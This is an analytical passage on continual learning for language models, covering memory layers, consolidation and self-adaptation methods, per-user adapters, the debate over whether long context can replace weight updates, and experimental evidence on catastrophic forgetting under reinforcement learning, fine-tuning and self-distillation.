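The original method needed a model built with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) does the same with a Qwen model of about 494 million weights, and each training step updates about 1.4 million weights.

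A few slots could probably hold a fact like "R20 is the code for foreign suppliers". It is less clear that an accountant's feel for which leases are risky is stored in any particular place, and these experiments taught only facts. Keeping lessons in separate slots keeps them from interfering with one another, but it may also prevent one lesson from helping with another, which would conflict with what Lampinen is asking for.

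### Moving lessons into slower layers

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In an ordinary transformer, attention adapts to every new token but retains nothing after the session ends, while the feed-forward layers never change after training. The paper's own design, Hope, adds layers that update at rates between these two extremes. One layer might update ten times as often as the next.

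Fast layers soon overwrite what they have learned. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore give the model periods in which it takes in nothing new and moves recent knowledge to a slower layer:

1. The system calculates the fast layer's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small module to the slower layer and trains only that module, until the model with the update and the module behaves as the model did before.
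3. It applies the update and clears old modules out of the fast layer, which makes room for new learning there.

*Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural consequence of squeezing experience into limited space, and the extra modules reflect that view. Sutton disagrees, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network.

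A second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, follows this consolidation. It builds on SEAL, the MIT system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025). A SEAL model reads a passage, writes out its implications and trains an adapter on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for writing implications that lead to better answers. In tests without the passage in view, a 7-billion-weight model that had never seen it answered 32.7% of questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while training on the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 47.0%, slightly higher than with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

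In the same test, Behrouz and colleagues' full method scored 48.9%, and their own run of SEAL scored 46.7%. Without the dreaming phase, their method's score dropped to 35.7%, so nearly all the improvement on this test came from the practice material and little came from consolidation. Consolidation helped more in another experiment, where a model learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from its pretraining data. A model that relied on context lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. With three rounds of consolidation, the model translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

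SEAL's reward depends on questions with known answers, so the supervision gap remains. Each passage in the experiments came with such questions, but a week of office correspondence doesn't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage. Scoring is also slow, at 30 to 45 seconds per set of notes, because each set requires training and testing a new version of the model.

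### Practice environments built after release

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses "dreaming" for a more ambitious idea, in which a model builds a simulation of the job it is doing, practises there, and keeps what works in its weights. Coding agents already have a command that summarises a long session, and he imagines one that would instead use a huge amount of computing to practise one user's work. He calls this much more speculative than self-distillation.

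His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner who had practiced for as long, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. A model could similarly get a lot of practice from a little real experience. If an attempt took 20,000 tokens at $10 per million, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 invented tasks would cost $3,200. A large firm could afford that occasionally, though it couldn't spread the cost over billions of sessions as a lab can.

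The difficulty is that the simulation may be inaccurate. Suppose the assistant simulates the firm's suppliers, and the simulated suppliers never mind late payment. After a thousand rehearsals, the assistant will have learned to pay late, and to do so confidently. Mistakes also add up over a long exchange. A simulator that gets each supplier's reply right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting a hundred replies in a row right.

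Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever scores well, including strategies that benefit from the simulator's errors. If 1,000 strategies would all do equally well in reality, but their simulated scores are off by random amounts that follow a bell curve, the top-scoring strategy will look better than it is by about three standard deviations. Trying more strategies widens the gap. EfficientZero could keep correcting its model of the game by playing the real game, which responds at once, but a company that pays a supplier late may not see the consequence until the supplier declines to renew the contract the next year.

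Sutton and Javed's objection to simulators fully applies here. Their design also plans with a learned model of the world, but real experience would keep correcting that model. A developer could do something similar by having the simulator predict last month's replies from earlier months, and allowing practice only on the parts of the job where the predictions were good. This would work for routine correspondence but fail for rare events, where there is little data to check the predictions against.

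### One set of weights for each user

If a model learns how a particular firm works by changing its weights, that firm needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it harder to keep costs down by sharing one copy among many users. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a token. When 64 people use the same model at once, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 64. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, so 64 separate copies would take up almost 9 terabytes, and the company running them would have to fetch 64 times as much data for the same output.

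Adapters largely solve the problem of serving each user different weights. In each layer, the server computes $Wx$ for all users together and then adds each user's own small term, $\alpha BAx$. For Llama 3 70B, a rank-16 LoRA adapter on one matrix per layer takes 94 MB, about as much memory as 300 tokens of the model's KV cache. Storing 64 of these adapters takes 6 GB. Test-time training needs more memory per user, even for a much smaller model. In Tandon and colleagues' model, 88 million of the 760 million weights change, which would take 176 MB per user at two bytes each.

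Efficient storage doesn't help if there is too little data to train on. Patel points out that one session may contain more than enough for a person to learn from but too little to train a more capable AI. Doc-to-LoRA partly solves this by training the second network in advance on a huge number of documents. That network learns how a document should change a model, so the user has to provide only one. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for experience, for example that a network trained on thousands of employees' first months could turn one new month of corrections into a good adapter.

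Adapters also create some maintenance problems. An adapter fits only the model it was made for, so the firm has to keep its original records and produce a new adapter whenever it changes models. Devine and colleagues' transferable network would make that easier. Each adapter also produces a slightly different model, and a developer can't test models for 100,000 firms every week as thoroughly as it tests its own releases. Finally, separate adapters protect each firm's secrets but also confine any cumulative learning to a single firm.

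### Against long context and notes

Companies can already use a simpler alternative to all these methods, which is a frozen model with a long context window, a search tool and a folder of notes. Few of the published experiments test against the strongest version of that setup. Lin and colleagues compare their method only with other ways of changing weights. Behrouz and colleagues do compare theirs with learning in context, but mostly in models of no more than 8 billion weights. Results at that size could make the new methods look worse or better than they would in larger models, which are harmed less by changes to their weights but also make better use of what they read.

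A convincing test would use a model as large as the leading ones and a long series of real assignments, perhaps 300 from one company's past year, with the corrections staff gave at the time. One system would keep its weights fixed and use context, search and notes. The other would use a new continual-learning method and could also keep notes, since weights seem to be a poor place to store things like tax codes. Both would get the same assignments and corrections in the same order, and the same computing budget, which would have to cover reading, writing notes, updating weights, simulated practice and a fair share of any special training beforehand. Only first attempts would count, so neither system could gain by storing an answer.

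The new method would have to do better on the later assignments, and in several different orders, to rule out a lucky sequence. To meet Lampinen's standard, it would also have to show that the number of corrections it needs for each new kind of work falls faster than it does for the system with notes. Only the companies that own the leading closed models can change their weights, so other researchers would have to run this test on the largest open models. If a method does better on a model with 8 billion weights but loses its lead on a full-size one, it has made up for the small model's weakness at reading.

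## Can a long context replace changes to the weights?

If a frozen model with a long enough context can learn whatever a job requires, companies have little reason to update weights for each customer. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that it can't. He sees longer contexts and better notes as ways to stop a model from losing track of information, and thinks building new knowledge is the harder problem. In his view, a longer context wouldn't turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5, just as better notes wouldn't turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

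### Copying a learner

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. It begins by playing at random, and an update rule keeps changing its weights so that it plays better. Suppose a transformer watches the program improve over a million rounds of this and learns to predict its next move. Developers then freeze the transformer and let it play by itself. Would it go on improving for another ten million moves, until it played better than anything it had seen? Byrnes thinks not, for these reasons:

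1. The program improves because its weights change, and each change builds on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
3. An ideal imitator could search through every possible computer program, find the deep Q algorithm and run it. A transformer can only imitate what its own layers can compute.
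4. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps. A system that runs them is changing weights, which is what the long context was supposed to make unnecessary.

He accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of learning, so a future model might match what people learn in a minute. He also thinks a model can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, since pretraining covers the subject. But he doesn't think it can imitate years of growth in a field absent from its training data.

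The argument about running every step is weaker than it looks, because an assistant can get good at the job without ending up exactly where some other learner would. Byrnes answers that training would then have to discover a new learning algorithm by search, and such searches take a great deal of compute. Researchers mostly use them to adjust a handful of settings. Even the ambitious searches choose among options that about 100 bits could describe, far less than it takes to write out a learning algorithm.

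One commenter got a small network to imitate a simple learner, a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning at step 100. But that rule only needs a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than updating millions of weights that depend on one another.

In algorithm distillation, researchers train transformers on the full learning histories of game-playing programs. Some of these transformers improve faster than the programs did. Byrnes doubts this shows that they have learned how to learn, because a transformer trained on a history in which a program finds a winning strategy can copy the strategy without knowing how to find one. He suggests using histories that end well before the program reaches its best play. If the transformer's score kept rising past anything in those histories,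 it would have learned how to learn. He found no such result in the papers he looked at.

### An unknown subject and a shelf of textbooks

In another thought experiment that Byrnes often uses, developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail, however long it reasons.

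The trouble is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ whose direction $M$ leaves unchanged or exactly reverses:

$$Mv=\lambda v$$

This means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what multiplying a vector by a matrix means, and the textbook explains that with other unfamiliar terms. A human student would need weeks or months to learn it, but her brain would change as she read, and sentences that were "gobbledygook" at first would start to make sense at a glance. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't save her much work. A model with frozen weights is always in the same position as the student before she started learning.

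CL-bench doesn't settle whether a long context can replace changes to the weights. Dou and colleagues gave models material that was new to them, such as the laws of an invented country, and the models often failed to apply it. But those laws are still made of familiar ideas like courts, fines and contracts. A model could master the test and still be unable to learn a subject in which nearly every idea is new.

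### What the layers allow

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, in which its layers run one after another. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for the current token and, through the KV cache, for earlier tokens. But layer 30's output can't reach layer 29 or below, even when the model moves on to the next token of the textbook.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it can take at most 80 sequential steps while it reads, whether a book has one page or a thousand. More text lets it do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. If understanding eigenvectors depends on understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on understanding matrices, the model has to work through all of these within those 80 layers. For the same reason, one commenter pointed out, a single pass can imitate only about as many ordinary training steps on the weights as the network has layers.

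A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can take up to about $LT$ steps in sequence. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to about 800,000 steps.

However, information from the top layer can return to the first layer only through the tokens the model writes. At the top of the network, Llama represents the current position with 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, while each token carries at most 17 bits. The cache keeps much of what the upper layers computed, but only the upper layers can read it, so the model has to write out a new idea before the lower layers can use it.

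### Can an explanation do the work of new weights?

One commenter argued that writing an idea out in the context may be enough, without changing the weights. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. When it reads the explanation back, its early layers may form a compact representation of the idea and store it in the cache, perhaps at the final full stop. Later tokens can then use it much as they would use knowledge in the weights. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't work. The commenter conceded that current models do this badly and that the training would be inefficient.

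Byrnes replied that the model's notes just add more textbook material, and that the textbooks already contain good explanations. He doesn't believe that any text, by any author, could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that was never trained on linear algebra.

His picture of a model that starts afresh with every token is slightly exaggerated. If an explanation gives the model a usable idea of a matrix by layer 20, then layers 21 to 80 can use that idea for every later token without working it out again. But the cache can't make the idea available at layer 1, which becomes a problem when ideas build on one another. If each new concept took another 20 layers, Llama's 80 layers would have room for only four. Notes would help only if they let the model reach a concept in fewer layers than the textbook did. We would need experiments to find out whether they can, because the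 network's design doesn't show how many layers an idea takes.

A model can also follow a procedure it doesn't understand, such as multiplying two matrices line by line on a scratchpad. Byrnes regards this as trivial, since a model could execute almost any program that way. By the end of the exchange, the commenter claimed only that AI research may not require new concepts as deep as linear algebra, because models already have the basic ideas of the field in their weights. Bookkeeping for a new client probably requires even fewer new concepts of that depth.

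In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this dispute. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed models the sequence of words along a random walk across it. After enough steps, the activations of open models with 4 to 27 billion weights came to mirror the grid's layout. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The open models scored only about 40% even on the easiest grids. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%.

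GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were written out, Gemini solved the task almost perfectly. So a model can absorb a structure from context and still be unable to use it, as Byrnes would expect. A written description can make the structure usable, as his critic would expect. But the researchers supplied the description, and every model had already learned what a grid is. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

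### Strong chess

Vladimir Nesov uses chess as an example, saying that in-context learning can't teach a model to play as well as the best humans. He thinks in-context learning, which ordinary pretraining produces, is worse than pretraining at grasping new concepts, though it needs far fewer examples. RLVR builds much stronger skills than either. Another commenter thought chess might simply take more compute to learn than most RLVR tasks.

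Nesov objects only to present methods. A model with frozen weights could carry a large internal state that changes as it reads, with the skill stored in the state and the method of learning in the weights. He estimates that current chips could handle a state of 85 GB, as big as a smaller model, for an extra $10 per million tokens. But he knows of no way to train a model to update such a state as effectively as RLVR updates weights.

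Chess would be a poor test, because every leading model has been trained on thousands of games and chess books. A fair test would need a new game of similar depth and a context long enough for a lot of practice. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out unfamiliar games as it plays, but people learn those games quickly, unlike chess, which takes them years to play well.

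### Imitation and other training

Byrnes believes that imitation can't teach a model to learn continually. He also believes that no training, including reinforcement learning, could make a long context an adequate substitute for changes to the weights. The evidence for the claim about imitation doesn't establish this broader claim.

Imitation is limited because a record of someone learning leaves out most of the learning. A transcript of a bookkeeper's first year would include her corrected invoices but not what changed in her head. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that record, because it rewards whatever method leads to success. Today's leading models have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so we can't infer much about what they can do from an argument about pure imitation.

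The limit on layers applies to every transformer, however developers train it. But it restricts only how much a model can work out in one pass, and a model that writes gets many passes. The claim that no training can make context sufficient therefore depends on the prediction about linear algebra, that a model won't be able to preserve new concepts by writing them down. If a model trained by reinforcement learning could learn linear algebra from the textbooks, that prediction would be wrong, though Byrnes could still be right about imitation.

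Some people who share his doubts about context have become less sure that those doubts matter much. One commenter, who claimed to be among the most prolific advocates of the view that in-context learning alone isn't enough, said that taking this view at face value had led to worse predictions. The commenter now leaned towards expecting that occasional fine-tuning, or distilling a model's own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. That would still mean changing the weights, but with methods developers already have.

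### Python for a reader from 1930

Models trained only on old text come closest to Byrnes's experiment, because later ideas are new to them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They built a series of such models and paired each with a modern model of the same design trained on web text. They gave every model a few Python functions in its context, then 100 tries at each problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

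The old-text models did far worse than their twins. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions. They also report slow but steady improvement as the models get larger.

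This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but the test was also hard for reasons unrelated to his argument. The models got examples instead of a textbook, and they had no training in reasoning at length before answering. Their training text was also poor. In a separate comparison, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. The models were also small. The largest in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which compares models with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930, is the 13-billion-weight talkie.

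Leaks in the training data could also make a positive result unconvincing. Some later text got past Talkie's filters, so the model picked up some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If a larger model learned to program from a textbook, the result would be convincing only if its training data contained nothing about computers.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) removed a single concept from the training data instead of a whole era. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on sums that never used zero as a number, although the digit could appear in answers such as 10. None of the models could handle problems with zero, and two larger models with a billion weights also failed. Adding 64 examples with zero to the 10,000 training sums raised accuracy above 60% for a model that had first learned English, and 1,024 examples raised it above 90%.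 Models not trained on English needed about twice as many examples.

Those examples changed the weights, so the experiment shows how little training is needed to add one simple concept to a small model. Nobody tried explaining zero to the models in context, which is the comparison needed for Byrnes's argument.

Changes to the weights don't guarantee understanding either. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

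### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried a small version of this. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then described to it some observations that led to modern physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, a starting point of general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. Hla writes that it mostly failed and repeated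 phrases from old books without connecting them.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, expects larger language models to fail too. He argues that a modern model might well derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but has no mechanism for the leap from sparse observations to the assumptions themselves. This objection would apply equally to a model whose weights kept changing. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems a physically consistent model of the world to reason with.

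The 1911 test measures invention, so it isn't a clean test of context. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and his first ideas about gravity and acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model could have all of this in its weights before the test began. Success with frozen weights would show that the model can develop a major theory in context from parts it learned in training. Failure could mean that it couldn't come up with the new ideas it needed, that it couldn't build on the ones it had, or just that too little text survives from before 1911 to train a capable model.

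### A new construction in October

Byrnes supported his view by observing that AI systems had succeeded in mathematics without coming up with useful new conceptual frames. That is harder to maintain since 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as a famous class of intractable problems.

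The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years before OpenAI released one. Her husband Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that it first seemed to her like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", full of unexplained references to earlier work. But she also said that it used a completely new construction. A computer has checked a version of the proof, so the construction works, even though people had barely begun to understand it when the proof came out.

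Earlier evidence had been more mixed. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced small new abstractions, but he noted that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

Together these results are strong evidence that language models can invent. They may also show that a model can understand its own new ideas through context alone. If the weights stayed fixed while the model worked on the Unique Games proof, it must have defined new objects and then used them correctly, which it couldn't have done without understanding them.

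The results don't show how much of the ability came from context, though. They came from an unreleased internal model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), so outsiders can't check what it trained on or whether its weights changed during the work. The model also started with decades of complexity theory in its weights. Human researchers were making progress from the same literature, and *Quanta Magazine's As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three of them rushed out a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Building a new construction from familiar concepts is a great achievement, but it is different from learning a subject whose basic vocabulary is missing from the weights.

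### Holding out category theory

Removing linear algebra from modern training data would be very difficult, because physics, statistics and computing use it throughout. A model trained on text from before 1931 could instead be taught category theory, which mathematicians introduced in the 1940s. Its ideas conveniently build on one another, since functors connect categories, natural transformations connect functors, and the definition of an adjunction uses all three.

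Researchers would need a much larger old-text model than talkie, trained to reason at length on mathematics from before 1931. They would compare five versions:

- One has no textbooks, which gives a stateless baseline and reveals any leaks.
- One keeps its weights frozen but has the textbooks in context and can write as many notes as it likes.
- Another frozen version has the same books, but reinforcement learning has first trained it to learn other unfamiliar subjects from textbooks.
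- One trains its weights on the books and on exercises it writes for itself, and can still consult the books in the exam.
- The last does the same exercises on a different subject before it reads the books, to show whether extra practice alone would help.

The answers to the exam questions wouldn't be in the books, and each question would need anywhere from one new idea to four or more. Every version except the baseline would get the same total computing budget, including its notes and any training on the new subject.

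If Byrnes is right, the frozen versions will answer simple questions about categories but fail on adjunctions, even when allowed to write ten times as much, and the version that trained its weights on category theory will do much better on adjunctions. If the frozen version trained to learn from textbooks does as well as the weight-trained version, but the ordinary frozen version does worse, then imitation was the obstacle and other training can overcome it, at least for a subject this deep. If both frozen versions do as well as the weight-trained one, changing the weights mainly saves the model from rereading the material. If every version fails on adjunctions, the model was too weak for the experiment to show anything about context.

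## Can a model be updated repeatedly without losing old skills?

If some lessons have to go into the weights, a working assistant will need many updates. Cursor's live training produces a new version about every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. If each update destroyed a thousandth of what remained of an old skill, only 17% of the skill would be left after a year. Testing each update wouldn't reveal the problem, because a score of 80% on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.3 points, far more than the loss from one update. Live training, self-distillation and the newer continual-learning methods all depend on such losses not adding up.

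### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

A toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. It outputs $a$ for a domestic invoice and $a+b$ for a foreign one. The right output for a domestic invoice is 1, and the model starts with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it gets those right. Developers then train it only on foreign invoices, where the right output is 3. The error depends on the sum $a+b$, so each training step raises both weights equally until $a=2$ and $b=1$. The model now gets foreign invoices right but outputs 2 for domestic ones. The weights $a=1$ and $b=2$ would have handled both kinds, but the error on foreign invoices is the same for either pair of weights.

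The same thing happens in a large network. A step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the old task's error by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

A new lesson also improves an old skill if their gradients point in similar directions, but damages it if they point in opposite directions. Once the model has fully learned the old skill, that skill's gradient is close to zero. The remaining damage then grows with the square of the step size, so large steps are especially risky.

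Besides forgetting old skills, a network can lose plasticity, meaning it learns new skills more slowly or not at all. Some units may stop responding to any input, so training no longer changes them. In 2024, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported that ordinary networks trained on a long series of image tasks eventually learned new ones no better than a shallow network would. As a remedy, they proposed continual backprop, which repeatedly resets little-used units.

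### Some reasons for optimism

Several studies cited in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) support Lampinen's view that scale and pretraining reduce forgetting. A larger network has more room to learn new skills without disrupting old ones.

A low score can also exaggerate how much skill a model has lost. A little more training restored Nemotron 3.5 Super's performance on million-token inputs, so the ability had probably become hard to use rather than disappeared. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) separates lost knowledge from lost memorisation and shows that one can increase while the other decreases. A bookkeeping model that can no longer recite last year's invoices may still file new ones just as well, so tests of old skills should use new cases.

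The third reason is that on-policy training causes less forgetting than imitation. *RL's Razor* compared the two by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Among versions that learned the new task equally well, GRPO left scores on older tests nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in scores on the older tests.

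### The KL law

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A developer can calculate this KL divergence without any old data. To test how closely it tracks forgetting, the researchers pretrained a three-layer network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. In the language models, the KL function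 explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Distance between weights can be a misleading measure of forgetting. In the two-weight model, the solution that forgets domestic invoices, $a=2$ and $b=1$, is closer to the starting weights than the one that retains them.

A single image can illustrate why on-policy training keeps the divergence small. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.7, "8" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.2. If training keeps only the correct attempts, "4" and "8", the network moves towards 0.875 for "4" and 0.125 for "8". The new distribution diverges from the old one by $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats. An annotator who labels every even digit "8" would move the network by $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. Both networks would be perfectly accurate. A proof in the paper shows that filtering the model's own attempts gives the perfectly accurate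 distribution closest to the original. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but divergence in that direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, at 93%.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning itself reduced forgetting. For the digit task, they calculated the fully accurate labels closest to the network's existing outputs. When they fine-tuned the network on those labels, it forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. So imitation can be safe if the examples are close enough to what the model would have done anyway, which an expert's examples often aren't.

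### What later work did to the law

Other researchers have confirmed that models usually forget less with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, but the link between forgetting and KL divergence looks weaker in their experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which would explain about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested models with 7 and 8 billion weights. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. With six data points behind each correlation, this is weak evidence either way.

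Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that the law measures drift on the wrong questions. A model forgets an old task because its behaviour on that task changes, and behaviour on the new task is a good guide only when the two are similar. They prove a limit on the loss:

$$|\text{old score}-\text{new score}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

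Here $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is loose. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token would still allow a loss of 71 points out of 100.

Their experiments are less encouraging for reinforcement learning. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. With Qwen3-VL-4B and GRPO, the average score was 59.3% when they tested each task right after training on it, but 48.5% when they tested all five at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. They suspect that earlier studies reported better results partly because those studies used old datasets, which the models might already have seen in pretraining.

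Some of the disagreement may come from how much the old and new tasks overlap. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically that a form of reinforcement learning creates almost no pressure to change an old behaviour that is well separated from the new one. For example, learning chemistry may leave a model's French untouched. Forgetting is harder to avoid when two clients' software gives the same tax code different meanings, because the behaviours overlap.

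On-policy training also has a weakness. The model's attempts change as it learns, so its training data changes even if the problems stay the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful attempts from reinforcement learning runs and used them to fine-tune fresh copies of the models, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model learning to program, the average success rate on each problem ended 12.4 points below its best level with the original order and 4.3 points below with shuffled data.

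In a reinforcement learning run on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 28.2 points, counting each problem at its best score during the run, but then lost 17.5 of them. Its average score still rose, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the losses.

Forgetting can stop learning altogether. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, ordinary reinforcement learning stalled within 150 steps. As the model forgot how to solve puzzles it had solved before, it stopped producing correct attempts at them, so training had nothing to reinforce. The network could still learn, although the stall resembled a loss of plasticity. When Shen and colleagues mixed the model's earlier successes into training, it reached 58.6% instead of 31.8%.

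### Self-distillation over four tasks

Self-distillation is on-policy too, and in Shenfeld's later SDFT experiments a model learned three skills in turn while keeping the earlier ones. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result with SDPO, the version of self-distillation whose teacher sees feedback or a successful attempt. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, and gave them ten tests after each stage. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which started at 61.6.

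| Method | After mathematics | After science | After tool use | After coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, teacher frozen | 64.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, teacher moves 5% towards the student at each step | 60.6 | 55.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

SDPO learned faster at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first stage, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. GRPO finished at 57.3% on mathematics and 57.7% on tool use. Olmo-3-7B-Think showed a similar gap, ending at an average of 59.9 with GRPO and 45.6 with SDPO.

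The total collapse began when the answer format changed. The mathematics and science tasks asked for the final answer in a box, while tool use needed a different layout. The collapsed model wrote the command for a box over and over. Once the student began to overuse the command, the moving teacher did too, and it rewarded the student for this at every token. A model stuck in this loop scores zero on every task, even if it retains the skills. Putting coding third prevented the total collapse, but tool use still fell below 1%.

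SDPO also lowered some scores outside its training subjects, even before the model moved to a new task. After training on mathematics alone, the frozen-teacher version fell from 62.9% to 58.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles. The largest losses came on tasks that were moderately similar to the training data. Performance usually improved on very similar tasks and mostly held steady on very different ones.

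Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that builds on *RL's Razor*. On-policy training corrects the student's own attempts, but the teacher determines what they are corrected towards. In the digit example, a teacher given "8" as the example answer will push the student towards "8", even when the student's own "4" was just as correct. Unless the teacher favours the successful behaviour closest to what the student already does, the student changes more than it needs to.

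The number of tasks probably does not explain the difference from SDFT, since SDPO's average dropped sharply at the third task and SDFT also learned three. The difference more likely comes from the information each teacher was given. SDFT's teacher was given an expert demonstration, while SDPO's was given a correct solution the model had written earlier, so it could reinforce the model's own habits.

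The strength of the updates may also explain the difference in forgetting. Wang and colleagues gave SDPO ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step, following the settings in earlier work. GRPO saw only about 400 questions in each of the first three stages, which may be why it forgot much less here than in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. The choice of teacher still matters on its own, because the frozen and moving teachers used the same learning rate.

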